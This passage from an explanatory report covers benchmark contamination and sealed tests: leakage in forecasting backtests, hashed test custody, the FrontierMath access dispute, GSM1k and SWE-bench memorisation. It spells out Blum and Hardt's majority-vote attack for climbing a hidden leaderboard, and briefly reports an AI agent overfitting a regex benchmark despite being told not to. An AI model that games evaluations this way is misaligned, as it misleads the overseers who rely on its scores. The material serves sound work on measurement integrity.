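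The other source is a clean control, a second model whose training ended before any of the test questions resolved. The auditor measures how much each model's score worsens from questions before the audited model's cutoff to questions after it, then subtracts the control's change from the audited model's. In an invented example, the audited model's score goes from 0.12 to 0.20 and the control's from 0.19 to 0.22. The inflation is 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.05, and the leakage-adjusted score for the earlier questions is 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17.

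The control model may be a better or worse forecaster overall, but timing has to affect the scores both models would get without leakage equally. An old, weak model may have so little information about either period that its score hardly changes between them. The auditor would then mistake the effect of the stronger model's more recent training data for leakage.

### Planting a leak to test the methods

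Zhang and Stadie checked the methods on leakage they had created. They trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, on the same 95 million tokens (word fragments) of text, mixed with invented news articles about 988 forecasting questions. The articles reported the outcomes for one copy and had them removed for the other. They randomly assigned each question's article to appear 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 times.

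The leaky copy gained nothing on questions with no articles. Its Brier score improved by about 0.01 on questions with one article and by 0.063 on questions with 64. Among the questions with 64 articles, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula's prediction fell within the margin of error in seven of ten groups, but was too high for the hardest questions.

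At the planted cutoff, the leaky copy's score jumped by 0.052 and the clean copy's by 0.012. The leaky copy's jump overstated the true average inflation, which was 0.024. Because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", the leaky copy had also learned to lean towards "no", which lowered its score on later questions. A jump therefore shows that something happened at the cutoff, but its size is an unreliable estimate of how much to subtract from a score. In Zhang and Stadie's simulations, the control method's 95% intervals contained the true inflation in 94% to 100% of runs, but the simulated data met the method's assumptions, which real data may not.

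### Results for commercial models

On forecasting questions, Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2.6 with models that had later cutoffs, and none showed a significant jump at its own cutoff. They used the control method on five models, with GPT-5 as the control each time. All five had looked better on the earlier questions, but none showed significant leakage after the adjustment. For one, Qwen3.5, replacing GPT-5 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the leakage estimate from 0.020 to 0.055, the kind of error expected from a weak control.

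These results don't rule out leakage in the models. The control tests could reliably detect only leakage of about 0.05 to 0.10, while the planted articles had inflated scores by just 0.024 on average.

A more sensitive comparison used earlier OpenAI models' live forecasts, which ForecastBench keeps and which can't contain leaked answers. Measured against those forecasts, GPT-5.5's score jumped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.124. Only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, and jumps at dates with no cutoff reached 0.048, so the evidence is suggestive but not overwhelming. On dated programming problems, where other researchers had already documented contamination, GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores jumped by 9 to 10 percentage points at their own cutoffs and did not jump significantly at the other dates tested.

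### Tracing leakage claim by claim

In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (February 2026), Zhang, Chen and Stadie examine the reasons that models give for their forecasts. Their software splits each explanation into separate claims and searches for the date when each claim became public. It then reruns the model with different subsets of the claims to calculate how much each one moves the forecast, known as its Shapley value. The leakage rate is the share of the total influence that comes from claims nobody could have known on the forecast's supposed date.

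They used 2,769 yes-or-no questions. This table gives the leakage rates on the 1,942 that resolved before the cutoffs of all three models tested.

| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to ignore later information | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Also told to review its own answer | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Date-filtered search | 13.1% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| Date-filtered search and claim checking | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

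The other 827 questions resolved after every model's cutoff, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers. Without search, measured leakage on these questions was at most 0.6%, which suggests that the measure rarely finds leakage where there is none. With date-filtered search, it was 17% to 19%, all of which must have come from the retrieved pages.

The last row of the table shows TimeSPEC, a method that removes any claim that fails the date check, searches again for replacements, and bases the final forecast only on claims that passed. Compared with date-filtered search alone, it cut leakage by 83% to 89% on the older questions and lowered accuracy (measured as 1 minus the Brier score) by 0.3 to 1.5 points. But the software can check only the claims that a model writes down, so a model that has partly memorized a result may still give a confident forecast and support it with older evidence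 that passes the check.

### Many strategies, one history

Investors had trouble with backtests long before language models existed. A trader might buy a share whenever its average price over the last few days is above its average over a longer period. Pairing each of ten short periods with each of twenty long ones gives 200 versions of the rule, and some will have made money in the past by luck.

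The usual measure of an investment strategy is the Sharpe ratio, which is the strategy's average return above that of a safe asset divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) calculate in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that the best of ten independent strategies with no skill, tried on one year of data, will have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.57 on average. With five years of data, trying about 45 such strategies is enough to produce a ratio of 1. This is the same effect as picking the best of 27 identical models. Setting aside part of the history for a final test doesn't reliably prevent it, because the researcher may already know what happened in that period.

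Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction. It compares a strategy's Sharpe ratio, SR, with SR₀, the ratio that the best of N strategies without skill would be expected to reach:

DSR = Φ[ (SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + (γ₄ − 1)SR²/4) ].

Here T is the number of returns, and Φ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The terms γ₃ (skewness) and γ₄ (kurtosis) adjust for returns that don't follow a normal distribution, such as those with occasional huge losses. A strategy that only matches SR₀ gets 0.5, and a value near 1 means that luck would rarely produce such a good result. The value isn't the probability that the strategy works. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this confusion among five common mistakes.

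*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) shows how demanding the correction can be. Its log contained 545 trials and its test covered 139 days, which puts SR₀ at 0.26 per day, or more than 4 per year. None of its strategies came close to this threshold, which may be too high because the calculation treats the trials as independent. Most sellers of strategies don't report the number of trials (N), so an investor usually can't calculate SR₀.

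Bailey and colleagues note one exception to the practices they criticise. Leinweber and Sisk presented a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results on the next six months of data, which nobody had yet seen.

### When is a backtest enough?

Backtests are good enough for most decisions during development. A team can use one to find bugs, compare prompts or discard a weak model. Leakage usually raises a forecaster's backtest score, so a forecaster that scores badly anyway is unlikely to do well live. The team should still count its attempts.

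A backtest used to support a public performance claim should use questions that resolved after the model's training cutoff and documents that come from an archive or have passed a strict filter, and the organisation should report every version it tried. *FinForesight* (2026) gives some evidence that such a backtest can come close to live results. It compared three models on three kinds of financial forecast, using events after their training cutoffs. With ordinary search, backtest and live scores differed by 0.120 on average. Limiting the search to pages from before the forecast date reduced the difference to 0.062, and having a language model screen the pages as well reduced it to 0.029. A company could run a similar comparison on a small live sample and then rely on the backtest for the rest, if its claimed lead is clearly larger than the remaining difference. If its questions come from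 before the cutoff, it should report a leakage-adjusted score and the assumption behind it. Zhang and Stadie themselves prefer live tests whenever the auditor can wait.

A live record sometimes takes too long to collect. Five years of live forecasts may not include a single financial crisis, and nobody can score a ten-year forecast made today until 2036. The developer of a simple statistical model can retrain it on the data available in 1990, 2000 and 2010 and test each version on the decade that followed. A language model is harder to test this way because its training data usually covers all those decades, and a version trained only on older text would be too outdated to represent the current one. Its developer can publish a corrected backtest now, clearly labelled as a backtest, and start logging live forecasts the same day.

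## How can a test set stay sealed until development ends?

The answer to a live forecasting question can't leak, because nobody knows it yet. Most other tests have answers from the day they are written, so a set of labelled scans or maths problems stays secret only if everyone who handles it keeps it confidential and the scores don't gradually reveal the answers.

### Who writes, holds and runs the test

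*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes an occasional sealed exam for language models, with the work divided among four groups. One committee sets the rules, a second selects and seals the tasks, operators run the models, and a fourth group writes the report. People who submit tasks may not enter a model in the same round. Under this arrangement, nobody who gains from a high score sees the questions, and no single group can alter both the questions and the results.

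People other than the official custodians may see a hidden test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. To confirm that people could solve every puzzle, the organisers had between 2 and 10 members of the public try each one, including the hidden ones.

Before testing any model, the custodian publishes a hash of the test. Cruz and Aji propose hashing an encrypted archive and releasing the contents afterwards, so that anyone can confirm the organisers didn't swap questions or edit answers after seeing the scores. The organisers should also publish a hash of the encryption key, because some encryption methods let a dishonest author prepare one file that decrypts to different contents under different keys. If they hash the questions in a Merkle tree, they can also reveal a single disputed question and prove it was in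 the original set. These hashes don't show who has read the questions, so outsiders must rely on access records, contracts and the custodian's word for that.

### Freeze, open, publish

The order of events matters as much as the secrecy.

1. The developer freezes the model and the scoring rule, and publishes a hash of both. If the model runs only on the company's servers, the developer can give a version number, which is weaker evidence.
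2. The custodian opens the test and runs it once.
3. The custodian publishes every result, including the bad ones.

The first step stops the developer from tuning the model to the test, and the third prevents selective reporting.

Wang and Du (2026), in *FLMNet*, followed this order when they compared models that predict what people will click on. Before reading any test data, they listed every trained model they would report, with its random seed and file hash. The list also specified which competing model each would be compared with, what lead would count as a win, and how they would interpret a result in the opposite direction. Their software recalculated each model's validation score and rejected the file if the score differed by more than 0.000002 from the one recorded in training. It then wrote a receipt, calculated the test score, and blocked any further runs. Wang and Du reported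 every model on the list.

They also describe a public leaderboard that had no such rule. Its operators trained 16 versions of a model called FinalNet and published the one with the best test score, 0.98574. The score is the chance that the model ranks a clicked item above an unclicked one. A developer who hadn't seen the test results would have chosen the version with the best validation score, which got 0.98554 on the test. The difference is a fifth of what researchers in this field usually treat as meaningful, but selecting by test score gives every model on the leaderboard this kind of advantage without improving the model.

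Wang and Du could still have cheated, because all five datasets are public and they had the answers throughout. They acknowledge that the software can't detect a test run saved to a different folder, and they describe no outside timestamp for the roster. The file hashes use MD5, the function under which twelve different presidential predictions shared one hash. One test set had also been unsealed earlier. Its published validation and test data seemed to come from different days, so the team pooled and redivided them, then found that they had already used a third of the new test rows to choose between models. They disclosed this, retrained every model and repeated the selection.

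Mu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HydroJEV*, avoided that problem by creating the test data after freezing the design. They studied Jev, a fast model that sorts alarms in a water network into cyberattacks, physical faults, normal changes and faulty sensors. In each round they hashed the question for the model, the source code and the analysis script, and only then generated new alarms in a simulator. The script analysed each set once, after which the set became development data for later rounds.

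Mu and colleagues reported that one of their results did not hold on the fresh data. They had combined Jev with a hand-written decision tree, using Jev's output when it classified an alarm as harmless and the tree's otherwise. On the four sets used to design and check this combination, it scored 0.047 higher than the tree and 0.049 higher than Jev on macro-F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 that gives the four classes equal weight. On two fresh sets, it scored 0.001 lower than the tree and 0.035 lower than Jev, and it failed all four planned tests. A more cautious version classified an alarm as harmless only if Jev and the tree agreed, and otherwise used a slower language model. This version passed its test on the same fresh sets and handled 35% to 38% of the alarms without the slower model.

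Here too, the researchers controlled their own test set. They wrote the simulator and reserved the random seeds for the fourth round in advance, so they could have generated the sealed alarms early and looked at them. This would be impossible if the seed came from a public random number announced after the freeze, like the one Panossian used to assign test slots.

### How scores leak a hidden test

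In many competitions, entrants can't see the test answers but can submit predictions and learn their scores. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, warns that if teams keep adjusting their models to these scores, the models can end up fitted to the test questions.

Entrants can work out a sealed test's answers from the scores they receive. In a test of 4,000 yes-or-no questions, changing one answer moves the score by 0.00025. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, rounded scores to 0.00001 in 2015, so an entrant could change one answer at a time and see from each new score whether the change was right. Recovering the whole key this way takes about 4,000 submissions, but random guessing produces a misleading score with far fewer submissions.

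### How random guesses climb a leaderboard

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject.

1. Submit k sets of random answers.
2. Keep the ones that score above 50%.
3. For each question, take the majority vote of the kept sets.
4. Submit the result.

Suppose the leaderboard uses n = 4,000 questions. A random submission scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, or 0.79 points. The submissions that land above 50% score 50.63% on average. So each kept submission is right on any given leaderboard question slightly more often than it is wrong, by an edge of ε = 0.0063. One such vote is nearly worthless, but the edge builds up over many. With about k/2 kept submissions, the expected number of correct votes is 2ε√(k/2) standard deviations above a tie. Substituting for ε, the majority is right with probability of about

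Φ(√(k / πn)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Random submissions | Best single submission | Majority vote, leaderboard questions | Majority vote, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 57.1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% | 50% |

The second column shows that the gain from reporting the best of many tries soon levels off. Combining the submissions inflates the result far more, because the attacker uses information from every score. An attacker who also reversed all the answers in the rejected submissions and included them in the vote would reach about 65% after 1,000 submissions.

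Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the leaderboard. The attacker's leaderboard score rose steadily, while accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed at chance. The attacker doesn't need to know which 4,000 count, but the attack works only on questions that a guess can get right. If the model has to write a program or derive a formula, random submissions all score zero, though a team can still use the scores to choose between real models.

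### Submission limits, the Ladder and the reusable holdout

Kaggle's main defence was to limit how often a team could submit. The attacker's gain grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test questions, so a quarter as many submissions, or four times as many questions, halves it. One submission a day for 90 days would still gain about 3.4 points on 4,000 questions, and a team with several accounts can get around the limit. Rounding the reported scores slightly doesn't help much, since Blum and Hardt's proof still holds when those scores are off by up to 1/√n, or 1.6 points on 4,000 questions.

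Their alternative, the Ladder, withholds most scores. It stores each team's best score so far. If a new submission beats that by more than a margin η, the team sees the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise the leaderboard shows the old score again, and the team learns only that it hasn't clearly improved. Random submissions soon stop beating the best so far, so the attacker has little to combine.

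No matter how a team chooses its k submissions, the displayed score is very likely to be within a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true accuracy of its best one, where n is the number of test examples. The proof relies on the team getting little feedback. Scores run from 0 to 1 and the displayed score rises only in steps of about η or more, so it can rise only about 1/η times, and a short message could record all the feedback. This limits the number of possible sequences of submissions, and a large test set is unlikely to be misleading about any of them.

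The error therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions instead of its square root. The guarantee is still weak at ordinary sizes. For 4,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, the theorem guarantees at best that the displayed score is within about 22 points of the truth, with 95% confidence. The Ladder did better in experiments. Against a version of the attack adapted to it, its displayed score strayed no further than the best single random submission would. Blum and Hardt also reran 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the Ladder moved a few of the top ten by one or two places. The attack shows that entrants could exploit displayed scores, but they don't usually seem to. That contest had shown little overfitting anyway, like most of those in the meta-analysis of Kaggle competitions.

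Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a more general tool, often called the reusable holdout. An analyst works freely on the training data but can reach the held-out data only through an algorithm, for example to check how accurate a model is. If the model's accuracy is similar on both sets of data, the algorithm confirms this and reveals nothing else. If the two accuracies differ, the model has overfitted, and the algorithm returns the held-out accuracy with random noise added. This use of noise comes from differential privacy, a set of methods that limit how much any single record can affect what an algorithm reveals.

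*The Generic Holdout* compares how many questions a held-out set of n items can answer. The number is exponential in n if the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, proportional to n if the analyst chooses questions in response to ordinary scores, and proportional to n² with the reusable holdout. Doubling the set therefore lets the reusable holdout answer about four times as many questions. Dwork and colleagues show that only questions that reveal overfitting count toward the n² limit, so an analyst who rarely overfits can ask exponentially many. The method assumes that the training and held-out items come from the same source. This is true for a hospital that has divided its records at random, but a language model's training text differs greatly from an exam, so its developer would need a public half of the exam to use in place of the training set.

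The same paper offers a simpler rule for custodians who answer only "pass" or "fail". Ten such answers can form at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, so they can make a misleading result at most 1,024 times as likely. If the test has a one-in-a-million chance of misleading about any one fixed model, that chance rises to at most about one in a thousand after ten answers. The rule gives no useful protection when a custodian reports scores to five decimal places, because the number of possible patterns is then far too large.

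### Kaggle, ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis

Kaggle also protects the final ranking by basing it on a separate hidden set. Entrants get no feedback from this set until the contest ends, so the majority-vote attack does not improve scores on it. The public leaderboard, which shows scores during the contest, may still be misleading until then.

The 2025 ARC Prize contest ran on Kaggle and used the same division, with 120 "semi-private" puzzles for interim scores and 120 fully private ones for the final result. On 120 puzzles, a score of 50% has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. ARC Prize also tests commercial models on the semi-private puzzles, which requires sending the puzzles to the companies' servers. It requires the companies to agree not to retain the data but acknowledges that puzzles may leak over time, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. *ARC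 Prize 2025* describes the fully private set only as "theoretically free from leakage".

Developers can practise on public puzzles, but ARC Prize treats a score as verified only if it comes from a hidden set and its own testing process. For the 2026 contest, ARC Prize also expects leading entrants who want a prize to publish their solutions. Outsiders can then check how the winning solutions work, although they can't see the hidden puzzles used to test them.

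Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks commercial models, has been moving towards secret tests. In September 2026, it doubled the weight of held-out material in its main index to 40%, to make the ranking harder for laboratories to game (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists tests with 60% of the weight in version 5.0 of the index as private. Held-out material doesn't always include the questions. For CritPt, a physics test, the company counted only the solutions as held out in its September announcement. Withholding the solutions stops a model from memorising the official answers, but a developer who has the questions can pay physicists to solve them.

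| Arrangement | What developers can see | Main way it can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, public leaderboard | Repeated scores | Entrants adapt to the scores |
| Kaggle, final ranking | Nothing until the contest ends | Someone with access to the answers |
| ARC Prize, semi-private set | Scores, and questions that reach their servers | Repeated scores, and companies that keep the questions |
| Artificial Analysis, private tests | Scores, and questions that reach their servers | Companies that keep the questions |
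| Held-out answers only | All the questions | Developers solve the questions themselves |

Methods for hiding questions from a company that runs its own model are a separate subject.

### FrontierMath: who could see the problems?

Custody can also fail because outsiders don't know who has access to the test set. Epoch AI, a research institute, announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a benchmark of hundreds of original, unpublished maths problems, on which the leading models scored below 2%. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. An updated version of the FrontierMath paper, posted the same day, was the first to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

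In January 2025, a contractor who had worked on the project complained publicly that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Epoch then confirmed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said its contract prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

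Later that month, Epoch explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch was also preparing a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. This was an improvement, but the new set has the same weakness as any test that holds back only the answers.

The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Epoch's test used a different version of the model, probably less computing time and a different selection of problems, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the problems. No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke its promise. But readers in December couldn't allow for the possibility that it had, because they didn't know that the company reporting the score could see the test. A custodian should publish, along with the first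 score, who paid for the test, who owns it and who has had access to the questions and to the answers.

### A sealed Olympiad for language models

Cruz and Aji want to combine these safeguards in one event, modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Many existing contests hide the test questions but announce the type of task months ahead, so teams can build a system for that task alone. In the proposed event, entrants wouldn't know whether they would face reasoning problems, information extraction or something else.

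A published syllabus would tell teams the input format, scoring method and limits, such as 30 seconds per question. Anyone could propose a task, along with a scoring method, the source of its data and an estimate of its running cost. The committee would choose a varied set, look for loopholes, seal the tasks and publish their hash. Teams would freeze their entries before anyone revealed a task, and the organisers would run all the entries with a single test program that they controlled. They would then publish the scores, followed by the tasks, scoring code and test program.

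Developers of downloadable models would submit the model files, while companies could enter a model that stays on their own servers. Cruz and Aji would report these two groups separately, because the organisers control the whole process only for the downloadable models. Models with outside tools, such as search, would compete in a separate track. The proposal includes a threat model, which lists what could go wrong at each stage.

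| Stage | Threat | Proposed defence | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and sealing | Tasks resemble text already online, or an insider leaks them | Similarity checks, a small committee, a published hash | Paraphrased copies are hard to find |
| Freezing entries | A company changes the model on its servers | A stated version, a short test period, some questions asked twice | The company may secretly route questions to another system |
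| Running the test | Prompts, time limits or retries favour some models | Policies fixed in advance, and a full rerun after any correction | The test program may still contain errors |
| Reporting | One overall score hides large differences | Separate results for each task and track | A few tasks can't represent every ability |

Asking the same question twice is a weak check for whether a company has switched models. If the answers differ, such as 3/4 converted to 75% the first time and 0.75% the second, the company may have switched models, or the same model may have varied its answer. Freezing entries is a stronger defence because each team has to choose its entry before seeing any task. A team then can't test 27 variants on the exam and reveal only the best, as Meta could on Chatbot Arena. The organisers would still have to stop one company from entering several models under different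 names.

Cruz and Aji haven't yet run a pilot. They expect the event to be hard to organise, and they acknowledge that good task writers may not want to spend days working confidentially on something unproven.

### Who finds the errors in a secret test?

The main objection to sealed tests is that outsiders can't correct them. Public tests often contain mistakes that can change the ranking. Cruz and Aji cite a corrected version of GSM8k, a public set of school maths problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected version. Researchers could correct GSM8k only because they had the questions and answers. With a secret test, everyone depends on the custodian to find the mistakes, and a careless custodian might never notice them. Artificial Analysis did correct errors and ambiguities in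 one test's answer keys in September 2026, and changed the marking of another so that slow but correct programs no longer counted as failures.

The Olympiad keeps the test secret only until the scores are in. Outsiders can then check the answer key, search for copies of the tasks online and rerun the downloadable models, using the hash to confirm that they have the test the models took. Corrections may still come after the apparent winner has advertised its victory for months. Rerunning every entry also requires access to the frozen models, some of which may have been retired by then.

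Delayed release works less well for a leaderboard that reuses its questions, because publishing them ends their usefulness. Its custodian could release each year's retired questions, or let a few outside experts inspect the current ones under a confidentiality agreement. Publishing every model's result on each numbered question would also help, even without the question text. For example, if all the strongest models give the same "wrong" answer to question 212, the answer key is probably wrong.

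How soon a custodian can publish old questions depends largely on how hard they are to replace. Mu and colleagues could generate 200 new alarms whenever they needed them, so they lost little by publishing a used set. Because a FrontierMath problem can take a mathematician days to write, its owner will want to use it for as long as possible.

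## Do sealed tests give different results from open ones?

A secret test is expensive to write and hard for outsiders to correct, so it matters whether its results differ from an open test's. In some studies, scores barely changed when models moved from familiar questions to new ones. In others they fell by 8 or 15 percentage points, and in one experiment from nearly perfect to almost zero. The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. A score can drop because the old questions had leaked, developers had tuned their models to them, the new questions are harder, or an answer key contains mistakes.

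### Repeated scores did little harm on Kaggle

Most Kaggle contests divide the test items at random between the public leaderboard and the private final ranking, so if entries do better on the public items by more than chance would explain, teams probably adapted to the public scores. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests from before 2020, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

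In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average gap was usually within 2 points and was about as likely to be negative as positive. Five contests had larger gaps. In one, the data hadn't been divided at random. In another, the 4,000 or so test items came from the brain recordings of seven people. In the other three, the public or private part had only 90 to 209 items. Among the top tenth of submissions, which had probably adapted most, large gaps were more common than chance would explain, but the effect was only about 1 point in the biggest contests, one of which received more than 35,000 submissions.

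Later publications describe some exceptions. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) recounts a particle-physics contest in which the public leader finished eighth after semi-automatically adjusting its settings to raise its public score. On *MS MARCO* (2021), a benchmark for search engines, the best entry on 5,793 public queries ranked third or fourth on average on 45 private ones, though 45 queries are too few to separate overfitting from luck. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on past Kaggle contests, reports that submissions sometimes overfit the public rankings, so it uses the private ones. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) highlights the contests with the largest gaps between public and private results, which doesn't show how common such gaps are. A fall in rank can also exaggerate overfitting, since a tiny change in score can move an entry several places in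 a close contest.

AI agents may make tuning a bigger problem, because they can tune for weeks. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, danluu left an agent to work for a month on a regex engine (software that searches text for patterns) and told it not to overfit. On the public set of speed tests the agent had worked with, its engine was 1.4 times as fast as a leading rival. On a different set it was 10 times slower, and some searches took too long to finish. This was only one experiment, and the two sets may contain different kinds of search.

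The Kaggle result is weak evidence about contamination, because a model that had trained on the whole test set would do equally well on both halves and the gap would be zero.

### New photographs for ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt two image-recognition tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, to see how models perform on entirely new items. Researchers had been competing on both tests for almost a decade. The team took new photographs from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions to make tests of 2,000 photographs for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

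Every model did worse on the new photographs. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by about 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues divide such a drop into three parts:

old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error.

The adaptivity gap is what developers gained by tuning their models to the old photographs. The distribution gap comes from differences between the old and new photographs, for example if the new ones are harder. Sampling error comes from chance in which photographs the team drew, and with 10,000 of them it is unlikely to exceed 1 point.

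One model's drop can't separate the first two parts, but the pattern across many models can. If tuning were to blame, newer models should have lost more, because their developers had tuned them on top of years of earlier tuning. In fact, they lost less. On ImageNet, the relationship was roughly

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points,

so a 10-point lead on the old test became an 11-point lead on the new one. The order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that their photographs were slightly harder, and they could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest photographs they had collected. The author of a new sealed test could therefore see every score fall by 11 points even if no developer had overfitted or cheated.

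### A private copy of a school maths test

Contamination is a bigger worry for language models than for those image models, which learned mainly from training sets made for the task. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, looked for its effect by creating GSM1k, a private counterpart to GSM8k, the public set of school maths problems. People wrote all 1,205 GSM1k problems without AI help.

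The new problems had to be as hard as the old ones, so the team matched the number of steps and the size of the answers, then tested the problems on people. Annotators asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a timed test, 14 other annotators solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. The new test was therefore about as hard as the old one, or slightly easier.

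"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" compared models' scores on GSM8K, a public maths test, with their scores on GSM1k, an unpublished test of 1,205 questions written to match it. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. If a model's true accuracy is 70%, its scores on two tests of this size typically differ by about 1.9 points by chance, so an 8-point drop needs another explanation. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's dropped consistently, while the GPT, Gemini and Claude models of the time barely changed.

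Leaked questions probably explain only part of this. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8k tended to drop more, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the models that dropped most gave that text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with feedback on individual steps in maths solutions, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this feedback passed on the test's reasoning without the questions. The Llemma models showed little overfitting even though their published training data contained a few GSM8k problems. Overfitted models could still do some maths, and Phi-2 solved more than half of the new problems despite losing 6 points.

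### SWE-bench Verified

A newer case involves SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, each based on a real bug in an open-source Python project. The model has to fix the bug without seeing the tests used to check the fix. OpenAI compiled the benchmark in 2024 but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the reasons.

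To look for leaked solutions, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the correct fix and 15 turns to draw out details that the other model hadn't been shown. A second model graded how much each answer revealed. OpenAI also checked the most serious cases for signs that GPT-5 itself had revealed the answer.

All three models reproduced material from at least some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini produced details of its description and the corrected code. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment from the changed code word for word. GPT-5.2 was given part of a task description about missing usernames and produced the actual fix, including a check for missing passwords that wasn't in the description.

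These examples show that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model had seen or how much that raised its score. One clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks (6.2% of the benchmark) that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a setting called "edit_only" that the description never clearly asked for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it had learned about the setting from a later version of the software.

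OpenAI also found many faulty tests. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests rejected correct solutions over details that the task description didn't specify, such as the name of a function. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't requested. If all 82 are unsolvable without leaked information, a model that lacks it can't score above 83.6%, and the record at the time was 80.9%. Leaks also help more when tests are faulty, since a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the function name that the test requires.

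OpenAI recommended switching to the public part of a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, because it had found fewer and milder leaks when it questioned models about the tasks, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI later audited that benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Keeping SWE-bench Verified secret wouldn't have prevented leaks, because the fixes were already public in the projects' own code, and it would have made faulty tests harder for outsiders to find.

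### How many copies does it take?

Researchers can measure the effect of a leak directly by putting the test in the training data themselves. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small language models on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

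With 10 or fewer copies of the test in the training data, scores were close to those of a model trained without it. With about 100 copies, they were near the maximum. But when the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, accuracy fell to 0.04% or less at every number of copies shown, because the models had memorised solutions without learning any maths.

The team detected a leak of a single copy with a more sensitive measure, the loss, which is lower when a model predicts the text of the official solutions better. They fitted a standard formula for how loss falls as the amount of computation C grows:

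loss = E + aC^(−α).

Here a and α are fitted constants, and E is the floor that no amount of computation would get below. For clean training data, the floor was 3.59, and almost all the models trained on even one copy got below it. Training on one copy had therefore changed the models, though not enough to raise their scores much. The floor is extrapolated from five small model sizes, and the team trained only one model for each combination of size and dose.

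Further training on fresh text also reduced the effect of the leak. So did making the model choose its words more randomly, because one wrong word can stop it from reproducing a memorised solution, especially a long one. Raising the "temperature", which controls this randomness, from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models and by a factor of about 2 in those trained on 10 copies or fewer.

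The threshold of about 100 copies probably doesn't apply to commercial models. A hundred copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training text and about a fifth of the smallest's, but would be a tiny fraction of the trillions of words used to train a leading chatbot. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and a strong model might need only a hint to solve a problem, whereas the models tested could solve almost none without having seen them in training.

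### Do private benchmarks last longer?

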